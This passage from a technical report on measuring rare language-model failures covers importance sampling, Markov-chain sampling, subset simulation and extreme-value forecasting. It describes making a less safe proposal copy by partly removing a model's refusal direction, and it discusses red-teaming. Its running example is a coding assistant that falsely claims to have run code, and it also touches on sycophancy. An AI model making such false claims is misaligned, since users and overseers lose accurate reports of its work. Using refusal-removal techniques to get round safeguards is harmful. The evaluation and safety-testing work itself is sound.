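At temperature zero, a failure with a 1% probability may never appear, however often the tester repeats the request. One response per request at temperature 1.0 would give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate but reveal little about which requests are risky. The number of responses also affected which model looked safer. With few responses per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but with 1,000 responses per request, it gave them to more.

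Counting requests with at least one failure magnifies the effect of judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 responses, it would flag 63% of requests at least once in 10,000 responses each, even if the model never failed. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

Even 10,000 responses per prompt are too few to measure the lowest failure probabilities. By the rule of three, a prompt that produces no harmful responses in 10,000 could still have a failure probability as high as 0.03%. Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 to within 10% would take a million responses to every prompt.

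### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed by drawing them from another model, called the proposal, that fails more often. The tester then weights each failure to correct for how much more often the proposal produces it.

For a fixed prompt, let M(y) be the probability that the model under test gives response y, and let F(y) be 1 if the judge calls y a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

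q = Σ M(y) F(y), summing over all possible responses.

Let A(y) be the probability that the proposal gives y. Multiplying and dividing by A(y) changes nothing:

q = Σ A(y) × [M(y)/A(y)] × F(y).

This is an average over responses from the proposal, with each failure counted as w(y) = M(y)/A(y) instead of 1. That ratio is the weight. The tester draws n responses from the proposal and computes

estimate of q = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) F(yᵢ).

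Each term has expected value q, so the estimate is unbiased. To find M(y), the tester runs the model under test over the finished response and multiplies the probabilities it gives to each token. This requires access to those probabilities, which a chat window does not provide.

The proposal must give a nonzero probability to every failure the model under test can produce (the support condition). Otherwise the sum leaves some failures out, and the estimate is too low on average. Language models usually meet this condition at temperature 1.0, but a proposal that cuts off unlikely tokens may not.

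The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the model under test:

A*(y) = M(y) F(y)/q.

Every weight is then exactly q, so a single response gives the right answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing q, but it shows that a good proposal should make failures common while preserving how often each kind of failure occurs relative to the others.

Suppose the coding assistant makes a false claim in one of every 10,000 responses to some prompt, and a proposal does so in 20%, with the different false claims in the right proportions. Every failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Among 500 responses from the proposal, the tester expects 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. Only the number of failures varies from test to test, so the relative error is

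√((1 − 0.2)/(500 × 0.2)) ≈ 9%.

Simple sampling would need about 1.25 million responses for the same precision, or 2,500 times as many.

### Why unequal weights reduce the saving

Real proposals make some failures much more common than others, so the weights differ and a few failures can contribute most of the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into a part that comes from how rarely the proposal fails and a part that comes from unequal weights. If the proposal fails with probability r, their formula gives

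relative error = √((1 − r + C)/(nr)),

where C is the variance of the weights among the proposal's failures, divided by the square of their average. When all weights are equal, C is zero and the formula gives the 9% above.

The next table uses the same example, but with weights that vary. Their logarithms are assumed to follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of the weights within the stated factor of the median.

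| Typical variation in weights | Relative error with 500 responses | Simple samples needed for the same error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1.25 million | 2,500 times |
| Factor of 2 | 12% | 706,000 | 1,400 times |
| Factor of 5 | 36% | 76,000 | 150 times |
| Factor of 10 | 140% | 5,000 | 10 times |
| Factor of 20 | 890% | 130 | None; simple sampling is four times better |

Large variations in the weights are hard to avoid when responses are long, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 18% on each token, and the differences are independent, the weights of 200-token responses vary by a factor of ten. The proposal in the last row still produces failures 20% of the time, so a high failure rate alone does not make a proposal good.

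### A less safe copy as the proposal

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by altering the model under test. They record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives candidate directions associated with refusing, and they use a smaller set of requests to help choose one. Partly removing that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less, without retraining. The amount removed is adjustable, and removing more produces more failures but also moves the proposal further from the original model.

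They use two techniques to keep the proposal close to the model under test. The first, mixing, averages the two models' probabilities for each token. This guarantees the support condition, and with an equal mix no token's ratio can exceed 2. But over 200 tokens, the product of these ratios could still be as high as 2²⁰⁰, so mixing alone does not prevent extreme weights in long responses.

Switching uses the altered model to generate the opening tokens and the model under test to generate the rest. Every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. This should work well for refusals, which models often signal in their first few words. It would work less well for the coding assistant if the false claim usually comes after the code, because the altered model would have to write most of the response.

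To choose the strength, the mix and the switching point, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. They draw responses using many random settings, then look for the setting s with the highest value of

Σ w(yᵢ) F(yᵢ) log Aₛ(yᵢ).

Here Aₛ(yᵢ) is the probability of response yᵢ under setting s, and the weight compares the response's probability under the model being tested with its probability under the random settings that produced it. The sum favors settings that make the observed failures likely, especially the failures the tested model would produce most often. The tester can reuse the same responses to score every setting. Angell and colleagues chose one setting for each model, using 10% of the requests.

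#### What the tests found

The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This reduction is useful but far smaller than the 2,500-fold reduction that equal weights would allow in the example. Angell and colleagues also found that, for every model they tested, the chosen setting had a lower error than proposals with various fixed strengths.

They then tested two failures closer to the false claims in our example: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). For each, they used 20 harmless but leading prompts, such as a question about the mating habits of a fictional tree octopus. A judge model counted a response as a failure if it was coherent and showed the trait. On Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as simple sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger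 for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

These comparisons are weakest for the lowest probabilities. If the true probability of failure is one in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 responses contains one failure on average, so the reference estimate has a relative error of about 100%. In the main comparison, Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the reference sample had no failures. That would exclude about 37% of requests with this true probability, and the reference estimates for the rest would average 1.6 in 10,000. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the method's estimates are accurate around 1%, but much weaker evidence for its estimates below one in 10,000, some of which are as low as five in a trillion.

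### Signs that an estimate is wrong

A tester should first check whether a few weights dominate the estimate. Suppose 500 responses from a proposal include 100 failures, of which 99 have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.04. The estimate is about one in 10,000, but the response with the largest weight supplies 80% of it. Without that response, the tester would have reported about two in 100,000.

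The effective sample size measures this dominance:

(Σ wᵢFᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢFᵢ)².

The effective sample size equals the number of failures when they all have equal weights. Here it is about 1.6, so the 100 failures give about as much information as one or two equally weighted ones. Angell and colleagues don't report effective sample sizes, so readers can't tell which of their estimates have this problem.

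When weights vary widely, most estimates are too low. In the table's row with a factor of ten, the median weight is about one-fourteenth of the average, because rare, very large weights pull the average up. A small sample usually misses those large weights, but if it includes one, the estimate can be far too high.

#### Failures the proposal never produces

The effective sample size can be high even when the proposal misses a whole type of failure. Suppose half of the assistant's remaining false claims are blatant ("I ran the tests") and half are vague ("this works"), so each type has a probability of one in 20,000. The proposal makes a blatant claim in 20% of its responses but a vague one in only one in 10 million. In 500 responses, the tester sees about 100 blatant claims with equal weights, for an effective sample size of 100, and almost certainly no vague ones. The tester therefore reports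 a rate of one in 20,000, half the true rate, with a relative error of 9%.

The estimator is still unbiased. About once in 20,000 tests, a vague claim appears with a weight of 500, and the estimate jumps to 100%. Averaged over all tests, these jumps exactly make up for the missing half. But nearly every tester will see a stable, plausible estimate that is wrong. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about their own method: testers cannot confirm from the observed weights that it covers failures nobody has observed.

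One useful check is to use simple sampling to collect some failures from the model under test, on prompts where it fails more often, and calculate how likely the proposal was to produce each one. A vague claim with a weight of 500 would reveal the gap. This check only works for types of failure that simple sampling can find.

The same gap limits what the tester can conclude from a clean result. If no possible failure has a weight above W, then q is at most W times the proposal's failure rate, just as the transfer rule limits the deployment rate. After n clean responses from the proposal, the 95% upper bound on q is 3W/n. But the tester can't establish W by sampling from the proposal. The tester can keep every weight at or below 10 by drawing a tenth of the responses from the model under test and weighting against the combined distribution. The guaranteed bound is then 30/n, ten times the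 3/n that the rule of three gives for simple sampling. Importance sampling can greatly improve an estimate, but without further knowledge about how the model fails, it does not give a better guaranteed bound than simple sampling.

### Training a proposal

Angell and colleagues need examples of failures to build and tune their proposals, and those may be hard to find after a good fix. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a copy of the model to fail. The training uses a surrogate, a signal that rises as the copy gets closer to a failure, such as the probability it gives to a particular word. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and the training procedure adjusts that penalty using the effective sample size.

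Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were a given word appearing in a short text. Such events are far simpler than a false claim, but they allowed the researchers to calculate accurate reference probabilities down to about one in a billion, which no sample of judged failures could provide.

For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of repetitions. Simple sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the copy, the method was at least 800 times as efficient. A factor of ten is a loose standard, but a developer could still use such an estimate to distinguish one failure a day from 1,000.

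The gain was much smaller for an event that can happen in more ways, the appearance of three given words in any order. When the event's probability was about four in a million, the method used 196 times fewer samples, but only 11 times less computation once training was included. At eight in 100,000, training used more computation than the method saved. For a failure probability near one in 10,000, the proposal may therefore not be worth training unless the developer can reuse it for many prompts.

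The surrogate also has to cover every important way of failing. Training a copy of the coding assistant to say "I ran the tests" would make blatant claims common but could leave vague ones as rare as before. The penalty can't make up for a type of failure that the surrogate doesn't cover.

### The model before the fix as a proposal

A developer who has just made a behavioral fix still has the model from before the fix, which fails more often and could serve as the proposal for importance sampling. It would need no steering or new training, and its failures would have arisen naturally. This idea is inferred from how importance sampling works, and Angell, Yang and their colleagues did not test it.

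The developer might not need new responses. The coding assistant's old model produced about 150 false claims on 3,000 prompts. If the developer saved those responses, it could run the fixed model over the 150 failures, calculate their weights, add them up and divide by 3,000. The result would be an unbiased estimate of the fixed model's average failure rate on prompts like those. If the fix made every false claim exactly 500 times less likely, every weight would be 1/500, the estimate would be one in 10,000, and the relative error would be about 8%.

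A real fix is unlikely to be so uniform. It may make most false claims almost impossible and leave a few nearly as likely as before. A single old failure with a weight of 0.3 would produce an estimate of one in 10,000, so the effective sample size could easily be close to one. Retraining can also change the model's wording throughout a response, which makes the weights vary more even if the meaning stays the same. If retraining replaces blatant claims with vague ones that the old model hardly ever made, the estimate will be too low but look precise.

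The old failures must also come from prompts the developer did not use for the fix. A model trained on a particular false claim may learn to avoid those exact words while still making similar claims, so the weights of the training examples would be misleadingly low. The old model must also have sampled without cutting off unlikely tokens, or the support condition may fail. Still, calculating 150 weights takes very little compute, and their spread would show whether the old model is worth using for a larger sample.

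### Sampling with a Markov chain

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from statistical physics that needs no altered model. They choose a score φ(y) that rises as a response gets closer to the rare behavior, and aim to sample from a tilted distribution proportional to

M(y) × e^(bφ(y)).

A larger b favors responses with higher scores. To sample from this distribution, they build a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response is a modified version of the last:

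1. Start with an ordinary response.
2. Cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending.
3. If the new version scores higher, keep it. If it scores lower by d, keep it with probability e^(−bd), and otherwise go back to the old version.
4. Repeat thousands of times, increasing b in stages.

The model's probabilities cancel out of step 3, so the tester needs only the text and its score. An outside tester could therefore use the method through any service that lets them continue a partly written response. A final calculation combines the samples from all values of b and reweights them to recover the original distribution.

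Dorman and colleagues tried this on a model with 8 million parameters trained to write children's stories. The rare behavior was text that a readability formula rated as very difficult. Each method generated about 400 million tokens. The Markov chain reached much rarer scores than simple sampling and gave narrower relative margins of error for them. But some estimates for the rarest scores changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran for twice as long. Dorman and colleagues think such estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

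The chain can also get stuck. When b was large, it often stayed on text that repeated the same syllable dozens of times, because nearly any new ending lowered the score. A chain stuck on one type of failure causes the same kind of error as a proposal that never produces the others. Dorman and colleagues check for this by running several chains and discarding the results for any b at which the chains disagree. That check would miss a type of failure that none of the chains reached.

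The method needs a score with many levels. With a yes-or-no judge, almost every response scores zero, so the scores can't guide the chain toward failures. For unsafe text, Dorman and colleagues suggest counting suspicious words. The coding assistant's developer could use a judge that rates from 0 to 100 how strongly a response implies that the assistant ran the code.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on their word events, giving the Markov chain 1.38 times as much computation as their own method. The chain estimated moderately rare events accurately but found no cases of any event rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues tested only simple events and were comparing their own method with a competitor, but the result is plausible because the chain makes local changes and may never reach a failure that requires a very different response.

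### From one prompt to many

Rewording the question about xenophobic attitudes changed the failure probability even more for Llama 3.1 8B than for Qwen2.5 7B. The worst rewording raised Llama's probability from an estimated 0.00000013 to 0.28, an increase of about two million times.

Some of these ratios may be exaggerated, because importance sampling may have underestimated the original probability and the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. Angell and colleagues therefore drew 100 new responses to each of 100 requests, in the original wording and in the wording with the highest estimate.

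| Model | Requests with a harmful response, original wording | Requests with a harmful response, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

These are simple counts, so they confirm that the effect is large without relying on importance sampling. However, the rewordings did not always keep the full meaning. In one original request, the user admitted wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording left out the intent to trick the shop. A model could reasonably treat the two requests differently.

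For the residual rate, the developer needs the average over many prompts and wordings. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the risk from unseen prompts. With m independent prompts, the variance of the estimated average is

(variance of q(x) between prompts + average variance of the estimates for single prompts)/m.

Importance sampling over responses reduces only the second term, so it helps much more with diffuse failures than with concentrated ones. If one prompt in 1,000 fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, a test of 3,000 prompts includes only three of those failing prompts on average. Even with a perfect estimate for every prompt tested, the relative error would be 58%.

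## Finding rare failing prompts without losing their probability

A random test of 3,000 prompts may include few or none of the prompts that cause concentrated failures, so developers also search for those prompts. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke failures, often revising each prompt based on the last response. This finds failures that random tests miss, but it also changes how often each kind of prompt appears. Testers have to correct for that change to estimate the residual rate from such a search.

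### Why a red-team success rate is not a residual rate

Suppose red-teamers send the fixed coding assistant 500 prompts in which a tool has crashed and the user insists on knowing whether the code ran. The assistant makes a false claim in 150 of its replies, so the red-teamers' success rate is 30%. If the assistant gets a million real requests a day and one in 10,000 is like these prompts, such requests cause about 30 false claims a day. If only one in 10 million is, they cause about one a month. The success rate is 30% in both cases, and it doesn't measure how often the assistant fails on other requests.

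The success rate also depends on how long and how cleverly the red-teamers searched. If they adapt their prompts to each model, the success rates for two models are measured on different sets of prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on invalid comparisons of this kind.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that testers of robots and vehicles who oversample risky situations also can't report the fraction of failures as the real-world rate. They have to weight each result, as importance sampling does for responses. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x under the distribution that the rate is meant to describe, and S(x) the probability that the search tries it. Each failure counts as D(x)/S(x) instead of 1.

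Human red-teamers can't provide S(x) or D(x). A program that generates prompts may be able to calculate S(x), but D(x) is still unknown for real traffic. Researchers therefore usually start with an artificial distribution with known prompt probabilities. Their estimates apply to that distribution, and the developer still needs the transfer rule to draw conclusions about deployment.

### Learning which prompts fail

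In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) built such a distribution from nine school arithmetic problems. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with slots, which gave about 100,000 equally likely versions of each. In one problem, a juggler has some balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on this problem occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7, one of 31 possible values. Asked for 2/7 of 84, the model answered 12 instead of 24.

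To find such patterns automatically, Kim and colleagues apply the cross-entropy method to prompts:

1. Start with every value of every slot equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, have the model answer them and keep the ones it gets wrong.
3. For each slot value, calculate its weighted share of the failures, which is the total weight of the failures with that value divided by the total weight of all failures. The weight is D(x)/S(x), with S(x) taken from the current proposal.
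4. Move the probability of each value a tenth of the way toward that share.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix the result with 10–50% ordinary sampling, so that no prompt has an extreme weight.

The final estimate again weights each failure by D(x)/S(x). Because every prompt comes from a known template, the tester can calculate both probabilities exactly.

Kim and colleagues report relative errors of around 1% for failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, and savings of up to 156 times compared with simple sampling. The savings vary greatly. These examples use 10% ordinary sampling:

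| Model and problem | Answers per vote | Failure rate | Relative error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.0% | 1.1 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 8 | 0.13% | 1.8% | 2.8 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 0.3% | 156 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, fish length | 16 | 0.061% | 1.0% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b, fish length | 24 | 0.017% | 3.9% | 3.6 times |
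| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | 0.6% | None |

Of the 52 savings reported at this setting, only six are more than tenfold, and the median is about 2.8-fold. For failure rates near 0.02%, the relative error was about 2.5–5% rather than 1%. The lowest failure rate Kim and colleagues measured was 0.017%, well above the 0.001% failure rate that corresponds to "five nines" (99.999%) reliability.

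The savings also depend on what counts as a failure. The model answers each problem several times, and Kim and colleagues count a failure only when the majority vote is wrong or tied. Voting removes scattered errors and leaves those a prompt causes consistently, which are easier to learn. Users of the coding assistant get only one response, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without voting. They also chose the best batch size for each comparison after seeing the results, which a developer running one test can't do.

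#### Why finding failures saves less than it seems

The juggling problem shows why a proposal may save little even when failures are strongly concentrated. Suppose the proposal picks 2/7 in 82% of problems, to match its share of the failures, and the other failures are random and spread evenly over the remaining 30 values. Failures become about 21 times as common. But a failure with 2/7 has a weight of about 0.04, while any other failure has a weight of about 5.4. Those few large weights make the estimate so variable that the tester gains nothing over simple sampling. A proposal that moves only part of the way toward the failure shares does better. After ten rounds, it picks 2/7 about 55% of the time, and the same calculation gives a 2.3-fold saving. The reported savings for this model and problem range from 2.4-fold to 5.4-fold.

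A developer could try this with the coding assistant by turning the programming language, the task and the user's wording into slots. After a good fix, the main obstacle is the first round, because the proposal doesn't change if the model makes no mistakes in a batch. Kim and colleagues left out nine combinations of model and problem because they found no failures in about 100,000 prompts.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

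Subset simulation, which the engineers Au and Beck introduced in 2001, avoids the need for early failures by using a score that shows how close each response is to failing. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) describes it as moving step by step from ordinary cases toward the failure region. The tester first estimates how often responses reach a modest score, then how often those go on to reach a higher one, and so on. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are the events of reaching each score and Fₘ is a failure, then

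p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁).

Every factor can be large enough to measure with a small sample, even when p is tiny.

Suppose the coding assistant's judge scores responses from 0 to 100 and counts 80 or more as a false claim. The developer draws 200 prompts from a specified distribution and keeps the 20 whose responses score highest. The lowest of those 20 scores becomes the first threshold. The developer then makes small changes to the 20 prompts to produce 180 more whose responses also reach the threshold. The procedure accepts or rejects each change in a way that preserves the prompts' relative probabilities under the original distribution, and it counts the old prompt again when it rejects a change. The developer then takes the top 20 of the combined 200 prompts and repeats the process.

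| Score to reach | Share of current prompts that reach it | Estimated probability under the original distribution | New prompts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 200 |
| 35 | 10% | 1% | 180 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.1% | 180 |
| 65 | 10% | 0.01% | 180 |
| 80 (a false claim) | 30% | 0.003% | 180 |

With 920 tests, multiplying four steps of 10% by a final 30% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a simple random sample of 920 prompts would have less than a 3% chance of containing even one failure.

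The estimate is still rough. If the samples at each step were independent, the squared relative errors would add up to

4 × 0.9/(200 × 0.1) + 0.7/(200 × 0.3) ≈ 0.19,

which is a relative error of about 44%. Simple sampling would need about 174,000 prompts to do as well. With 1,000 prompts per step, the total rises to 4,600 tests and the error falls to about 20%. In practice, both errors are larger because the new prompts resemble the ones they came from. In an engineering problem with a known answer, *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) still found that the method "drastically outperforms" simple sampling for rare events.

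### RareTrap

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation in a method called RareTrap. They write that red-teaming "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation" because it shows how a model fails but not how likely such failures are under a distribution chosen in advance.

RareTrap creates its own distribution of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" model represents tokens. The token nearest to each point becomes part of the prompt. To modify a prompt, RareTrap slightly changes the 200 numbers. It only needs to send prompts to the model under test and read the responses, so it also works on commercial models.

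Eshra and colleagues measured two failures that waste computing power: writing at least 20,000 tokens and repeating the same text almost endlessly. They scored responses by length and by a measure of repetition. They tested ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) for both failures, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for length alone. In all the results below, a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, generated the prompts.

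| Model | Estimated probability of 20,000 tokens or more | Prompts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 38.5% | 200 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.2% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 3,700 |

The minimum of 200 evaluations that Eshra and colleagues advertise comes from cases that did not need subset simulation. When at least 10% of the first 200 prompts caused a failure, they just counted the failures. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models.

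Eshra and colleagues present these probabilities as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The prompts are mostly meaningless strings of characters from different writing systems, which few users would send. Changing the surrogate alone lowered the probability for another model, Nemotron-Nano 9B, from 54.5% to 0.93%. Comparing two versions of a model makes sense only if the prompt distribution stays fixed, and even then the version that does better on these prompts may do worse on real ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so its result partly reflects the filter's behavior.

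The accuracy checks cover only fairly common failures. In four tests, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from simple sampling. Eshra and colleagues say they have not validated much lower probabilities. The lowest estimate they report is about 2 in 10,000, so the worked example's rate of 3 in 100,000 is lower than any they tested.

### When near-failures lead nowhere

Subset simulation works only if prompts with higher scores tend to lie closer to failing prompts. Response length met this condition surprisingly well. For Qwen3 14B, the thresholds in the test above rose from 330 to 562 to 20,000 tokens. About 39% of the prompts whose responses passed 562 tokens had responses that reached 20,000, so a moderately long response was a useful predictor of a very long one, even though few responses ended between those two lengths.

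A behavior that switches on abruptly gives no such warning. Suppose the coding assistant makes a false claim only when a log contains one particular error code, and otherwise says that it has not run the code. Every response to a log without that error code scores zero, even if the prompt differs from a failing one by a single character. The top 10% are then no closer to failure than the rest, so the search becomes random. Tied scores also cause problems when the behavior is less abrupt. In one of RareTrap's settings for Qwen3 14B, the threshold stayed the same from one step to the next, and Eshra and colleagues reported no probability after 5,500 tests.

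A score can also lead the search toward the less probable failures. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) gives an example of a system that can fail in two directions. The search finds failures in the direction that looks more promising at first, but most of the failure probability lies in the other, so the method severely underestimates the total. For the coding assistant, vague claims might raise the score gradually while blatant ones appear only after a tool crash. If prompts that lead to blatant claims make up 1% of those above the first threshold, a set of 20 starting prompts will include none of them 82% of the time, and a set of 100 will include none 37% of the time. As with Dorman and colleagues' Markov chains, comparing repeated runs helps only if at least one reaches the missing failures.

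Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, decided against both the cross-entropy method and subset simulation because each test gave only a yes-or-no result, with no score. Their simulated humanoid either fell or stayed up, and it typically fell once in 110,000 attempts. The cross-entropy method can learn from yes-or-no failures, as it did on the arithmetic problems, but only if the first samples include some failures.

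### Learning from a weaker model's failures

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used failures from earlier in training instead. A partly trained agent fails much more often, so they trained a second network on those failures to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting position. They used its predictions to choose where to test the final agent. They also tried this on a simulated racing car, counting crashes into walls as failures.

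The search for failures drew many starting positions, tested the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Random testing typically needed 198 times as many attempts to find a failure for the car and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid.

To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting positions from the ordinary distribution and tested each with probability √f(x), where f(x) is its predicted chance of failure. They counted each failure as 1/√f(x), averaged over all the tests, and multiplied by the share of positions the rule would accept. The square root gives the lowest variance when failures are partly random, because testing in proportion to f(x) would leave too few tests for the less risky positions. In the juggling problem, this rule would pick 2/7 in about 28% of problems and give a threefold saving. The predictor can be wrong about the overall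 failure rate, as long as it is right about how much riskier some positions are than others.

The predictor reduced the number of attempts far less for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure. With the predictor, getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 750 attempts instead of 11,000 for the car (about 14 times fewer) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (about 34 times fewer). Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because it found no failures in them, while the guided tests picked a version over three times as reliable. A developer with several candidate fixes has to make the same kind of choice.

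#### Using the model before the fix

The method is appealing after a behavioral fix because the developer already has a weaker model and its failures. The coding assistant's developer could train a classifier on the 150 old false claims and apply it to a large pool of real requests. The classifier determines how much more often the test includes each request, so the developer would not need to know the request's probability. The method also needs no access to the model's internals, unlike a search that follows the model's gradients.

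Suppose the model still fails on one in 10,000 requests after the fix, and the classifier marks 1% of requests as risky. If that 1% contains 90% of the remaining failures, a test with 1,500 risky and 1,500 other requests finds about 14 failures on average. A test with 3,000 random requests finds 0.3 on average. But the first test's estimate of the overall failure rate is only as precise as one from about 14,000 random requests, because the test will probably find none of the 10% of failures outside the risky group.

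The approach stops working if the fix moves failures elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues say it is not enough when the final agent's failures look nothing like the weaker agents' failures. In their experiments, replaying the starting positions that had caused failures in training was often efficient. For one humanoid agent, however, none of those positions caused a failure, although the agent still fell when started from others. GPT-5.4 scored perfectly on some categories of hard prompts but still failed in ordinary traffic, which fits the same pattern.

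This danger is probably greater for a behavioral fix than for the agents in the study. Ordinary training improved those agents generally, whereas a fix targets the failures the developer already knows about. If it removes all of them but leaves new ones among the other 99% of requests, the 1,500 risky prompts won't reveal them. If the test found no failures, the upper bound would be 0.2%, as in the stratified test that took half its prompts from tool crashes. If the developer had drawn 95% of the prompts from risky requests, only 150 would cover the rest, and the bound would be 2%.

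Uesato and colleagues suggest running simple sampling alongside the guided test and using the simple sampling estimate if that sample contains at least several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as simple sampling alone. The combination doesn't help when both samples miss the new failures, which is likely when those failures are very rare.

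## Forecasting failures at a larger scale than the test

With guided searches and random tests, developers have to find failures before they can measure them. A test with no failures is still useful, because some of its prompts were more likely to cause a failure than others. One prompt might produce a false claim once in 100 million responses and another once in 10,000. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that the highest of these probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. A developer can measure that trend in a small test and extend it to the number of requests the product will receive.

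The method needs the failure probability q(x) of each test prompt, not just a pass or a fail. The tester can estimate it from repeated responses or by importance sampling, or compute it from the model's token probabilities when the failure is a fixed piece of text.

### Three quantities to forecast

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000), for example, is the lowest failure probability among the riskiest 0.1% of prompts. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast three quantities:

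- **Worst-prompt risk** is the highest failure probability among n prompts. The forecast is Q(n) itself.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%. If Q(n′) = τ, the forecast is 1/n′.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. To forecast it, they draw n failure probabilities at random, using the measured values for most prompts and the extended trend for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

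Behavior frequency matters most for concentrated failures, while aggregate risk also includes diffuse ones.

### The straight line in the tail

Failure probabilities span many orders of magnitude and can't exceed 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln q).

A failure probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a line drawn through scores never predicts a probability above 1.

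The case for drawing a line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum settles into a stable shape after suitable shifting and rescaling, the shape must belong to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers very heavy tails, the Weibull family covers quantities with a hard upper limit, and the Gumbel family covers many distributions in between, including the bell curve.

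For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding ψ is

1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) when ψ is large.

The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in ψ. If the highest scores follow this pattern, the share of prompts S(ψ) with scores above ψ satisfies

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back to probabilities gives

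−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a),

where C = e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor.

To make a forecast from m test prompts, the tester converts their failure probabilities to scores and keeps the ten highest. About i/(m + 1) of all prompts should score at least as high as the i-th highest score. The tester uses ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares against the scores, then extends the line to a share of 1/n.

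The theorem does not establish that language models' scores belong to the Gumbel family, or how many prompts a test needs before the line becomes straight. Jones and colleagues support choosing the Gumbel family with an analogy to scaling laws in model training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as computation increases. They suggest that trying more prompts resembles running more steps of a search for a failure. This is only an intuition, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

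### A worked example

Suppose the coding assistant's developer measures the failure probabilities of 1,000 prompts. The top 1-in-100 prompt makes a false claim with probability one in a million, and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt does so with probability one in 10,000. The values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln Q by two-thirds. Two more tenfold steps give

9.21 × (2/3)² = 4.09,

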